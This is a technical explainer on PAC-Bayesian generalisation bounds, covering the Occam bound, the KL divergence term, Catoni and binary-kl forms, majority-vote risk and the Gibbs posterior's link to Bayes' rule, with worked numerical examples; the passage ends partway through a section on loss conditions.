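# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds and the KL divergence term

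## Generalisation error, priors, posteriors and KL divergence

PAC-Bayesian bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory that limit how much worse a learned predictor can do on new data than on its training data. The limit grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory that here measures how far the learner has moved from a starting point fixed before it saw any data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learnability. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson began the PAC-Bayesian line of work in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first bounds in 1998 and 1999. Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, links much of the recent interest to 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy applied such bounds to neural networks.

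### Risk, empirical risk and the gap between them

A hypothesis is a rule that takes an input and returns a prediction, such as a spam filter that labels an e-mail as spam or not spam. A loss function scores each prediction from 0 (correct) to 1 (as wrong as possible). In classification, the usual loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate.

The learner has n training examples drawn independently from an unknown source, and will later face new examples from the same source. The risk R(h) of a hypothesis h is its expected loss on a new example. The learner can't compute the risk without knowing the source, but can compute the empirical risk r(h), which is the average loss of h on the n training examples. The difference R(h) − r(h) is the generalisation gap, and a generalisation bound is an upper limit on it.

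Both assumptions about the data matter. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter. Its accuracy can change dramatically, and theorems of this kind don't cover the change.

Suppose first that someone fixes a single hypothesis h before seeing the sample. Its training losses are then n independent numbers between 0 and 1 with expected value R(h), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, limits how far their mean can stray:

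Pr( R(h) ≥ r(h) + t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The proof takes the exponential of the summed deviations, which independence splits into a product of n factors, and then controls each factor separately. For dependent data the inequality can fail outright. Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives the working form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

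With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.039. The probability is over random draws of the sample, since R(h) is a fixed, unknown number. In at most one sample out of twenty, the training error of h is more than 0.039 below R(h).

### Charging the whole class one price

The premise of that argument doesn't hold in learning, because a learner picks a hypothesis after seeing the data. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably make a lucky shot and be chosen, but the luck will not carry over to the competition.

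The standard fix is to prove a guarantee that holds for every hypothesis at once, and therefore for whichever one the learner picks. Suppose the class has M hypotheses and each is allowed a failure probability of δ/M. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the total failure probability is at most δ. The allowance becomes √( (ln M + ln 1/δ) / 2n ), in which the ln M term is the same for every hypothesis in the class.

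The ln M term makes the bound useless for a very flexible class. Seldin gives the example of a school with 2n students, where a learner tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The class contains all 2²ⁿ ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to the ID numbers. After seeing n students, the learner can always find an assignment with empirical risk 0. But at least half the school is still unseen, and the assignment can do no better than guess on those students, so its risk is at least 1/4. The bound still holds, because ln M is now 2n ln 2 and the allowance is at least √(ln 2), or about 0.83, whatever the size of the school. It therefore guarantees only an error rate of about 83 per cent at best, while random guessing has an expected error rate of 50 per cent.

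Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, discusses an experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues in which convolutional networks fitted images with random labels, yet generalised well when trained on the true labels. The random-label run has a large generalisation gap because nothing in the images predicts the labels. A bound that depends only on the class and on n must be large enough to cover that run, and it gives the same large number for the run on true labels. Bounds based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, have this problem. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on a given set of inputs, fail for much the same reason. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds*, also find such requirements too strict for deep networks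 at present, though they do not rule out that refined versions will work.

### Weights fixed in advance

The way out is to stop charging every hypothesis the same. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each hypothesis h in a countable class a weight P(h) ≥ 0, with the weights summing to at most 1. Seldin describes δ as a "confidence budget", and the weights decide how to spend it. Hypothesis h may fail with probability P(h)δ, so its allowance t(h) has to satisfy exp(−2n t(h)²) = P(h)δ. Solving for t(h) and applying the union bound, the chance that any hypothesis at all exceeds its own allowance is at most the sum of P(h)δ over the class, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all h simultaneously,

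R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ).

This is the countable-class bound, or Occam bound. A hypothesis of weight P(h) has a complexity penalty of ln 1/P(h), measured in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits; one bit is 0.693 nats). The bound holds however the learner chose h, because it covers every hypothesis in the class at once.

The weights must not depend on the sample, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a threshold fixed before the data are seen. An analyst who could assign the weights afterwards would give weight 1 to the selected hypothesis and incur no penalty. Subject to this condition, the weights can be chosen freely. Wilson stresses that they need not describe how the data arose or play any part in training. If they favour the wrong hypotheses, the bound still holds but is looser.

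A learner chooses among 1,024 rules of equal prior weight, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The choice of rule contributes ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats to the bound, and the confidence term ln 1/δ adds 3.00. The allowance for the gap between training and true error is √(9.93/2,000), about 0.07. If the chosen rule errs on 10 per cent of the training examples, its true error rate is at most about 17 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Squaring the number of rules, to a little over a million, raises the allowance only to 0.092.

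Giving one rule extra prior weight lowers the allowance substantially if that rule is chosen and raises it only slightly if another is. Suppose the analyst has a hunch and puts half the total weight on one of the 1,024 rules. That rule then has a KL term of 0.69 nats and an allowance of 0.043. The other 1,023 rules share the remaining half, so each has a KL term of 7.62 nats and an allowance of 0.073, up from 0.070.

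Unequal weights also make infinite classes manageable. Seldin gives the example of binary decision trees of unlimited depth, with 2 to the power 2ᵈ trees at depth d. Each depth gets a total weight of 1/2ᵈ⁺¹, divided equally among its trees. For a tree of depth 3, the log of the inverse weight is 8.3 nats, which gives an allowance of 0.075 when n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. For a tree of depth 8, it is 184 nats, and the allowance rises to 0.31. The deeper tree therefore gets a better bound only if it fits the data much better.

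The KL term can also be read as a message length. A code that gives shorter names to hypotheses with higher prior probability needs about log₂ 1/P(h) bits to name h, or 10 bits if the prior is uniform over 1,024 hypotheses. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) builds on this reading, and its bounds depend on how briefly the chosen hypothesis can be described rather than on the size of the hypothesis class.

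### From one hypothesis to a distribution

The Occam bound has two weaknesses. First, if a hypothesis is a vector of real-valued weights, a smooth distribution gives every vector probability zero, so ln 1/P(h) is infinite. Wilson correctly replies that a network on a computer has finitely many possible settings, so the bound does apply to it. Second, even in the finite case, the union bound is crude when many hypotheses have very similar losses, as *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) also points out, because it adds up their failure probabilities as though the failures never overlapped.

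PAC-Bayesian analysis deals with both by letting the learner choose a distribution over hypotheses. The terms are these:

- The prior P is a distribution over hypotheses that does not depend on the data on which one evaluates the bound.
- The posterior Q is any distribution over hypotheses that the learner chooses after seeing the data.
- The Gibbs predictor draws a fresh hypothesis from Q for each prediction and uses it once.

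The risk of the Gibbs predictor is the average of R(h) under Q, and its empirical risk is the average of r(h) under Q. Bounding the risk of a predictor that averages the outputs of many hypotheses, or takes a majority vote among them, requires a separate argument.

The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics and can mislead, because PAC-Bayesian bounds use them more loosely. In Bayesian statistics, the prior expresses what one believes before seeing the data. Bayes' rule turns it into exactly one posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observed data, then rescaling. In a PAC-Bayesian bound, the prior is a device for the proof and need not reflect anyone's beliefs. The posterior need not come from Bayes' rule either, because the guarantee holds for all Q at once, including the Bayesian posterior.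 Seldin notes that the Q that minimises the bound is typically not the Bayesian posterior. One reason is that the bound depends on the loss function, which plays no part in Bayes' rule.

### KL divergence

Once the learner returns a distribution, the price ln 1/P(h) needs a counterpart for distributions. That is the KL divergence of Q from P,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln( Q(h)/P(h) ),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. For continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum and densities replace the probabilities. It is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio Q/P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same distribution, that is, when the learner has taken nothing from the data. If Q puts all its mass on one hypothesis h, the sum has a single term, ln 1/P(h), which is the Occam cost again. Seldin likens the contrast with VC bounds to two restaurants. At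 a buffet the guests pay a flat price at the door, and in the PAC-Bayesian restaurant they pay on the way out for the dishes they took.

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If Q is a fair coin and P is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, KL(Q‖P) is 0.51 nats and KL(P‖Q) is 0.37 nats. The bounds always put Q first, so the divergence averages over the hypotheses that the learner uses.

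The order of Q and P in the KL divergence matters most where one of them is zero. If P gives some hypothesis probability 0 and Q gives it any positive probability, the ratio Q/P is infinite there and so is KL(Q‖P). The analyst set aside no failure probability for that hypothesis, so no finite allowance can cover it. Hypotheses with positive probability under P and zero probability under Q don't make the divergence infinite. With a continuous prior, the divergence is also infinite for any Q that puts all its probability on a single point, so the learner has to spread Q out. With distributions over functions, such as Gaussian processes, it can be infinite in less obvious ways.

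Spreading has a benefit of its own. Seldin splits the divergence into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = (average of ln 1/P(h) under Q) − H(Q),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how spread out it is. For a uniform distribution over k hypotheses the entropy is ln k. Return to the 1,024 rules and suppose that 32 of them do equally well on the training data. A learner who picks one of the 32 pays 6.93 nats. A learner who spreads Q evenly over all 32 has the same empirical risk and pays 6.93 − ln 32 = 3.47 nats, half as much. The first learner made a choice among the 32 that the data did not support, and paid for it. Wilson puts the saving in terms of messages: naming one rule takes 10 bits, but if any of the 32 will do, 5 of those bits are free to carry something else.

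Spreading Q over 32 rules halves the KL divergence but gives an allowance of 0.073, slightly worse than the 0.070 that the Occam bound gives for a single rule. This is because the theorem that covers arbitrary Q, in the form that Seldin derives, adds a term of ln(2√n), which is 4.15 nats at n = 1,000. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) identifies the same term as the amount by which the PAC-Bayesian bound is looser than the Occam bound when Q sits on one hypothesis. Q has to cover more than 2√n equally good rules, here at least 64 of the 1,024, before the reduction in KL divergence outweighs the added term.

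## The PAC-Bayes theorem and the origin of its KL term

The theorem that lets a learner choose any Q took about ten years to reach its present forms. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson analysed a Bayesian estimator in 1997. McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian theorems* (1998) then covered countable classes with weights fixed in advance, and predictors that draw hypotheses from a chosen subset U of the class in proportion to the prior. The distribution such a predictor uses has a KL divergence of ln 1/P(U) from the prior, as with the 32 good rules out of 1,024. McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) extended the guarantee to every posterior, over both countable and continuous classes.

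The early proofs were long. In *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (2003), McAllester solved a constrained optimisation problem to find the worst case, and credited Robert Schapire with simplifying and strengthening the theorem. In *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2002), Seeger gave a much shorter proof by convex duality and used a tighter form of the bound that he and John Langford had proved in 2001. Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004) then roughly halved the logarithmic term in n. Olivier Catoni's 2003 bound has the easiest proof. He developed his own line of work from that year onwards and collected it in the monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). Alquier, who was Catoni's doctoral student, thinks the field has largely ignored many of the monograph's techniques.

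### Catoni's form and its proof

Write R(Q) and r(Q) for the averages of R(h) and r(h) under Q, that is, the risk and the empirical risk of the Gibbs predictor. The loss lies between 0 and 1. Before seeing the sample, the analyst fixes the prior P, the failure probability δ, the sample size n and a number λ > 0. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, for every Q,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln 1/δ ) / λ.

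Hoeffding's inequality covers a distribution fixed in advance, such as P, but not the learner's Q. The remedy is an inequality that limits any average under Q by means of an average under P. Let E_Q and E_P stand for averages over hypotheses drawn from Q and P. For any bounded function φ that assigns a number to each hypothesis,

E_Q[φ(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[ exp φ(h) ].

This is the change-of-measure inequality. Solomon Kullback set the finite case as an exercise in a 1959 textbook, and Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved the general case in the 1970s. To derive it, rewrite the average under P as an average under Q, multiplying each term by P(h)/Q(h) to correct for the change:

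E_P[ exp φ(h) ] ≥ E_Q[ (P(h)/Q(h)) exp φ(h) ].

The two sides are equal unless P gives weight to hypotheses that Q never uses, and dropping those can only make the right-hand side smaller. Now take logarithms. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

ln E_P[ exp φ(h) ] ≥ E_Q[ φ(h) − ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ] = E_Q[φ(h)] − KL(Q‖P),

and moving the divergence to the other side gives the result.

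Suppose φ is 10 for one of the 1,024 equally weighted rules and 0 for all the others. The average of φ under P is about 0.01. If Q puts all its weight on the exceptional rule, the average under Q is 10. On the right-hand side of the inequality, the KL divergence is 6.93 and the logarithm of the average of exp φ under P is 3.11, which add up to 10.04. The two sides are nearly equal, and most of the right-hand side is the KL correction for moving the average from P to Q.

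For any Q and P, the KL divergence is the smallest penalty that works for every bounded φ, because it equals the supremum of E_Q[φ] − ln E_P[exp φ] over all such φ. Replacing the logarithm of the exponential average with another term leads to other divergences. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023) lists bounds that use the Rényi divergence and several others.

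To prove Catoni's bound, set φ(h) = λ(R(h) − r(h)). The inequality becomes

λ( R(Q) − r(Q) ) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z, where Z = E_P[ exp( λ(R(h) − r(h)) ) ].

This holds for every sample and already contains the KL divergence. It remains only to show that Z, which depends on the sample and the prior but not on Q, is rarely large.

The next step is to average Z over random samples. Z is itself an average over hypotheses drawn from P. Because the exponential is never negative, Tonelli's theorem lets one swap the two averages, provided that P does not depend on the sample. One can therefore average over samples first, for a fixed hypothesis h, and then over P.

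For a single h, we apply Hoeffding's lemma: if a random quantity has mean zero and its values lie in an interval of length 1, the average of exp(t × quantity) is at most exp(t²/8). Here the quantity for each training example is the expected loss of h minus its actual loss on that example, and t = λ/n. Because the examples are independent, the average of the product of these n exponentials is the product of their averages, which is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). This bound is the same for every h, so it also holds after averaging over P, and the average of Z over samples is at most exp(λ²/(8n)).

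Markov's inequality finishes the proof. A non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

ln Z ≤ λ²/(8n) + ln 1/δ.

Substituting this and dividing by λ gives Catoni's bound. The term λ/(8n) comes from Hoeffding's lemma, the ln(1/δ) comes from Markov's inequality, and the KL divergence comes from the change of measure alone. Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step in such a proof.

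The bound is smallest at λ = √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln 1/δ)), where the amount added to the empirical risk is √((KL(Q‖P) + ln 1/δ)/2n). This is the Occam bound with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln 1/P(h). But this λ depends on Q, and hence on the sample, so the theorem as stated doesn't permit it. Alquier describes the usual repair, which lists candidate values of λ in advance and splits δ among them. Using the values 1, 2, …, n adds ln n to the KL divergence, while geometrically spaced values add only about ln ln n.

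### The binary-kl form and the square-root form

Catoni's 2003 bound measures the discrepancy between training error and true error by their difference, which ignores where the two errors lie. A true error of 0.12 with a training error of 0.02 is a far rarer accident than a true error of 0.55 with a training error of 0.45, although the gap is 0.1 in both cases. The binary kl,

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

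captures the distinction. It is 0.070 for the pair 0.02 and 0.12, and 0.020 for the pair 0.45 and 0.55. The chance of so misleading a sample falls roughly like exp(−n kl), so with 1,000 examples the two accidents have probabilities of the order of e⁻⁷⁰ and e⁻²⁰.

The same proof works with φ(h) = n kl(r(h)‖R(h)) in place of λ(R(h) − r(h)). Because the binary kl is convex, kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) is at most the average of kl(r(h)‖R(h)) under Q, so a bound on that average also bounds kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)). The proof then needs a bound on the average of exp(n kl(r(h)‖R(h))) over samples, for one fixed h. Suppose the loss is 0 or 1 and h has true error rate p. The probability of k errors in n examples contains the factor pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and exp(n kl(k/n‖p)) has the same factor in its denominator, so p cancels and leaves a sum of n + 1 terms. Each term is the probability that a coin with heads probability k/n lands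 heads exactly k times in n tosses, so each is at most 1 and the sum is at most n + 1.

Hence Seeger's theorem has the term ln((n + 1)/δ). Maurer evaluated the sum more carefully with Stirling's formula and found that it is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8. He also extended the result to all losses between 0 and 1. The result is the Seeger-Maurer or binary-kl form: with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

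kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

There is no λ to choose. Maurer also proved that the sum is at least √n for 0-1 losses, so removing the √n, if possible, would take a different kind of proof.

The binary-kl form bounds a function of the true error. If b is the right-hand side, the largest p with kl(r(Q)‖p) ≤ b is a bound on the true error itself. Finding this p is called inverting the binary kl. Since kl(r(Q)‖p) is 0 at p = r(Q) and increases as p moves towards 1, bisection will find it, and Seeger suggests Newton's method.

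Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)², avoids the search at the price of a looser bound. Applied to the left-hand side of the binary-kl form, it gives 2(R(Q) − r(Q))² ≤ b, and therefore

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ).

This is McAllester's square-root form with Maurer's constants. McAllester's own versions had larger logarithmic terms, with 2n − 1 in the denominator.

### One example in both forms

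A learner has 60,000 training examples and returns a Q whose empirical risk is 0.02 and whose KL divergence from the prior is 5,000 nats. Set δ = 0.05. The logarithmic term ln(2√n/δ) is 9.19, so b = 5,009.19/60,000 = 0.0835. The square-root form gives

0.02 + √(0.0835/2) = 0.02 + 0.204 = 0.224.

To solve the binary-kl form, one tries values of p. At p = 0.13 the binary kl is 0.079, which is below 0.0835, and at p = 0.14 it is above, so the solution lies between them, at 0.134. The binary-kl form therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 13.4 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent for the other form, given the same training run and KL divergence.

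Pinsker's inequality causes the whole difference. At a training error of 0.02 and a true error of 0.134, the binary kl is 0.083 and Pinsker's lower limit for it is 0.026, less than a third as much. The inequality is nearly exact for error rates around one half, where a coin's outcomes vary most, and weak for rates near 0. A refined version, kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for q < p, does better when p is below 0.25. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, give the bound that follows from it. With b held at 0.0835, the three compare as follows:

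| Training error | Square-root form | Refined Pinsker | Binary-kl form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.204 | 0.167 | 0.080 |
| 0.02 | 0.224 | 0.205 | 0.134 |
| 0.40 | 0.604 | 0.755 | 0.603 |

The top row matters most for neural networks because they often fit their training data perfectly. When r(Q) = 0, the binary-kl form reduces to R(Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−b), which is slightly less than b, so the allowance shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. If the KL divergence stayed at 5,000 nats while the sample grew fourfold, the square-root allowance would halve and the binary-kl allowance would fall to about a quarter of its size.

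The logarithmic terms hardly matter at this scale. The square-root form gives 0.2249 with McAllester's 1999 constants and 0.2243 with Maurer's. The KL divergence per training example, here 5,000/60,000, determines almost all of the bound.

Catoni's 2003 form also gives 0.224 if the analyst happens to have fixed λ near its best value, about 49,000. An analyst who expected a divergence of 1,000 nats would have fixed λ near 21,900 and would get 0.294. Trying every whole number up to 60,000 adds 11 nats and raises the best result by about 0.0002. Catoni's 2007 monograph has a tighter bound,

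R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −(λ/n) r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln 1/δ)/n ) ] / [ 1 − exp(−λ/n) ],

which gives 0.134 at λ = 2n. It therefore matches the binary-kl form without any inversion, provided that λ = 2n was the analyst's choice beforehand.

### What "for all Q at once" buys

If the analyst had fixed Q before seeing the sample, the theorem would be unnecessary, because Hoeffding's inequality would apply to the Gibbs predictor as it does to a single hypothesis. In the example, the allowance would then be √(ln 20/120,000) = 0.005. The square-root form gives an allowance of 0.204, which is larger because that bound holds even when Q depends on the data.

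The learner may search for Q in any way. It can train a thousand candidates, abandon a search halfway, or use a method that nobody has analysed, and the guarantee still holds for whatever it returns, with no extra penalty for the candidates it rejected. This is because the guarantee fails only if Z is too large, and Z doesn't depend on Q. The learner can therefore choose Q by minimising the bound itself. McAllester contrasts this with guarantees for online learning algorithms, which weight many hypotheses at once and have to find every hypothesis that does well on the training data, whereas a PAC-Bayesian learner has its guarantee once it finds a single simple, accurate hypothesis.

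Only Q may depend on the sample. Chugg and colleagues stress that P, δ, n and λ must be fixed before the sample is drawn. The condition on n is easy to overlook. If someone computes the bound, dislikes it, collects more data and computes it again, the data have influenced n, and the stated failure probability no longer applies. Chugg and colleagues prove versions that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously by replacing Markov's inequality with Ville's, which limits the chance that a suitable random process ever crosses a threshold. For Catoni's 2003 bound, this change does not loosen the bound at the planned sample size.

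### Four premises and where the proof uses them

The prior must not depend on the sample, because the exchange of averages requires a fixed P. If it does, the bound can be false. In the school example, where a learner memorises the birthdays of n students out of 2n, the analyst could choose the memorised assignment as the prior after seeing the sample. The KL divergence and the training error would both be 0. With n = 1,000, the square-root form would then give an upper bound of 6 per cent on the error rate, when the true rate is at least 25 per cent. A prior learned from separate data is valid.

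The training examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the future examples. The proof relies on independence to multiply together one factor per example. If the 60,000 examples were 6,000 independent ones, each copied ten times, the correct n would be 6,000, and the square-root form would give 0.67 instead of 0.22.

Hoeffding's lemma requires a loss with a limited range, but squared error and logarithmic loss have no upper limit in general. *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models* (Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand, 2026) states the theorem under a weaker condition, that the loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. This means roughly that large deviations are no more common than for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The term λ/(8n) then becomes λσ²/(2n), and the two agree for a loss between 0 and 1, where σ can be taken as 1/2.

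Rivasplata and colleagues point out that these three premises are all used to bound the average of Z or its counterpart. The change of measure and Markov's inequality work without them. Bounding that average another way, for a prior that depends on the sample or for dependent data, gives a PAC-Bayesian bound with the same KL term.

The remaining premise is that the predictor is the Gibbs predictor, which people rarely deploy. They usually take a vote among the hypotheses or average their outputs instead.

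### From a randomised predictor to a vote

In classification with two classes, a short argument carries the bound over to the majority vote weighted by Q. Take any example on which the vote is wrong. At least half of the weight of Q must be on hypotheses that are wrong there, so the Gibbs predictor errs on that example with probability at least 1/2. The vote's error on the example is 1, which is at most twice that probability. Where the vote is right, its error is 0 and the inequality holds trivially. Averaging over examples gives

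risk of the majority vote ≤ 2 R(Q).

In the worked example, the binary-kl form therefore guarantees that the vote's error rate is at most 27 per cent. Ties count as errors. The argument also covers votes among more than two classes, where the class with the most weight wins, because the correct class can't have more than half the weight if it loses.

A predictor that averages real-valued outputs and takes the sign of the average is a different rule from the vote, but Seeger shows that the two agree if, at every input, the distribution of outputs under Q is symmetric about its mean. Gaussian processes satisfy this condition, as does a linear classifier with a Gaussian Q over its weights, for which the vote is the classifier at the mean weights. The outputs of a neural network aren't linear in its weights, so a bound on the Gibbs predictor gives no such guarantee for the single network at the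 centre of Q.

The factor of two is often pessimistic. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, describe an extreme case. Suppose that on every example just under half of the weight, say 49 per cent, is on hypotheses that get it wrong. The Gibbs predictor then errs 49 per cent of the time and the vote never errs, but the factor-of-two bound allows the vote an error rate of 98 per cent. The argument uses only the average quality of the hypotheses and ignores whether their mistakes cancel out. Germain and colleagues' alternative, the C-bound, also uses d, the probability that two hypotheses drawn from Q disagree on a new input. If R(Q) is below 1/2,

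risk of the majority vote ≤ 1 − (1 − 2R(Q))² / (1 − 2d).

In the extreme case, d is 0.4998 and the right-hand side is 0, which is correct. Estimating d takes no labels, so unlabelled data can help.

For a convex loss, no factor is needed. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of an averaged prediction is at most the average of the losses, so the risk of the averaged predictor is at most R(Q). With squared error, the averaged predictor's risk is lower than R(Q) by exactly the variance of the predictions under Q, averaged over inputs. The loss must still meet the theorem's other conditions, which squared error can do if, for example, the outputs and targets lie in a bounded range.

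One can also draw a single hypothesis h from Q and use it for all future predictions. Alquier gives a version of Catoni's bound for this case, with a failure probability that covers both the sample and the draw. This version replaces the KL divergence with ln(Q(h)/P(h)). The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio under Q, so the ratio for a particular h may be larger or smaller. The bound no longer holds for all Q at once, so the analyst has to fix in advance the procedure that turns a sample into Q.

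## The KL term as a regulariser

A PAC-Bayesian guarantee covers every Q at once, so a learner is free to train by minimising the bound itself. In Catoni's 2003 form, once the analyst has fixed λ, n and δ, only two terms depend on Q, and the learner has to minimise

J(Q) = r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ.

The first term falls as Q concentrates on hypotheses that fit the training data, while the KL term rises as Q moves away from the prior. The KL term therefore acts as a regulariser, a term added to the training loss to limit overfitting. The most familiar regulariser is a penalty on squared weights. The factor 1/λ sets the strength of the KL term.

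### The Gibbs posterior

The minimiser has an explicit formula. Define the Gibbs posterior as the prior reweighted by the exponential of −λ times the empirical risk:

Q_λ(h) = P(h) exp(−λ r(h)) / G, where G = E_P[ exp(−λ r(h)) ].

The constant G makes the probabilities sum to 1. Physicists call it a partition function. For any Q, the logarithm of Q(h)/Q_λ(h) is ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + λ r(h) + ln G. Averaging this under Q gives KL(Q‖Q_λ) = KL(Q‖P) + λ r(Q) + ln G, and the first two terms on the right are λJ(Q). Hence

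J(Q) = KL(Q‖Q_λ)/λ − (ln G)/λ.

The last term doesn't depend on Q, and the KL divergence is zero only when its two arguments are equal. The Gibbs posterior is therefore the only minimiser, and the minimum is −(ln G)/λ.

When the set of hypotheses is finite, a learner can compute the formula directly. Letarte, Morvant and Germain (2019), in *Pseudo-Bayesian Learning with Kernel Fourier Transform as Prior*, start from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and draw a finite number of random cosine waves from its Fourier transform. Each wave gets the same prior weight. They then update the weights without gradient descent, multiplying each one by exp(−β√n × loss) and rescaling them to sum to one. Here β is a constant and the loss measures how badly that wave separates the classes.

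For a neural network, nobody can compute G, because it is an average over all weight vectors. The usual substitute is to minimise J(Q) over a manageable family of distributions, such as Gaussians. By the identity above, this finds the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence to the Gibbs posterior. In a case Alquier works through, with a Gaussian prior and a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, the best Gaussian has the same explicit guarantee as the exact Gibbs posterior.

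### Two hypotheses

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, A and B. A is wrong on 10 per cent of 1,000 training examples and B on 15 per cent, but the prior gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9. Under the Gibbs posterior, the odds of A against B are (1/9) × exp(0.05λ). The last column of the table gives Catoni's 2003 bound on the true error with δ = 0.05.

| λ | Weight on A | Training error of Q | KL divergence (nats) | Bound |
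|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.142 | 0.015 | 0.445 |
| 44 | 0.501 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.210 |
| 100 | 0.943 | 0.103 | 1.96 | 0.165 |
| 200 | 0.9996 | 0.100 | 2.30 | 0.151 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 2.30 | 0.230 |

At λ = 10, each nat of KL divergence raises the bound as much as 0.1 of training error, and Q stays close to the prior. The two hypotheses have equal weight near λ = 44, and by λ = 200 nearly all the weight is on A. Raising λ further barely changes Q but makes the bound worse, because the term λ/(8n) keeps growing. An analyst who lists these five values in advance and picks the best one afterwards has to add ln 5 = 1.61 nats, which raises the best bound from 0.151 to 0.160.

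In general, as λ increases, the training error of the Gibbs posterior falls at a rate equal to the variance of r(h) under Q_λ, and the KL divergence rises at λ times that rate. Both stop changing when all hypotheses that still have weight have the same training error. Hypotheses with the same training error keep their prior proportions at every λ, so the Gibbs posterior in the earlier example spreads over all 32 equally good rules.

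### Log loss and Bayes' rule

Now let each hypothesis return a probability for every possible label, and let the loss be minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. This is the log loss. Summed over the training set, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that h gives to all the training labels, so exp(−n r(h)) is that probability, which statisticians call the likelihood of h. Setting λ = n turns the Gibbs posterior into

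prior × likelihood / G,

which is Bayes' rule. G becomes the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior gives to the observed labels. Multiplying J by n gives

n r(Q) + KL(Q‖P),

whose minimum is −ln G. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, used this identity to connect the two fields, and credited the observation to Peter Grünwald and, before him, Tong Zhang.

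Suppose a coin is equally likely under the prior to be fair or to land heads 80 per cent of the time, and ten tosses produce eight heads. The posterior probability that the coin is biased is then 0.873. The expected total log loss under the posterior is 5.25 nats, and the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.31 nats. Their sum, 5.56 nats, equals the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is 0.00384.

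For a log loss between 0 and b, Germain and colleagues substitute the minimum into Catoni's 2007 bound and get

R(Q) ≤ b/(1 − exp(−b)) × [ 1 − (Gδ)^(1/n) ],

where Q is the Bayesian posterior. For fixed b, n and δ, a higher marginal likelihood always gives a lower bound, a point that *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) also draws attention to. This gives a frequentist reason for the Bayesian habit of preferring models with a high marginal likelihood. Anyone who compares M priors on the same data has to add ln M to the KL term. The bound is on the average log loss of single draws from the posterior. Because log loss is convex, it also covers the Bayesian prediction, which averages the probabilities first.

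### What the loss has to satisfy

A hypothesis has infinite log loss if it gives probability 0 to a label that then occurs. The formula for the minimiser still holds in this case, but the guarantee requires some control over large losses.

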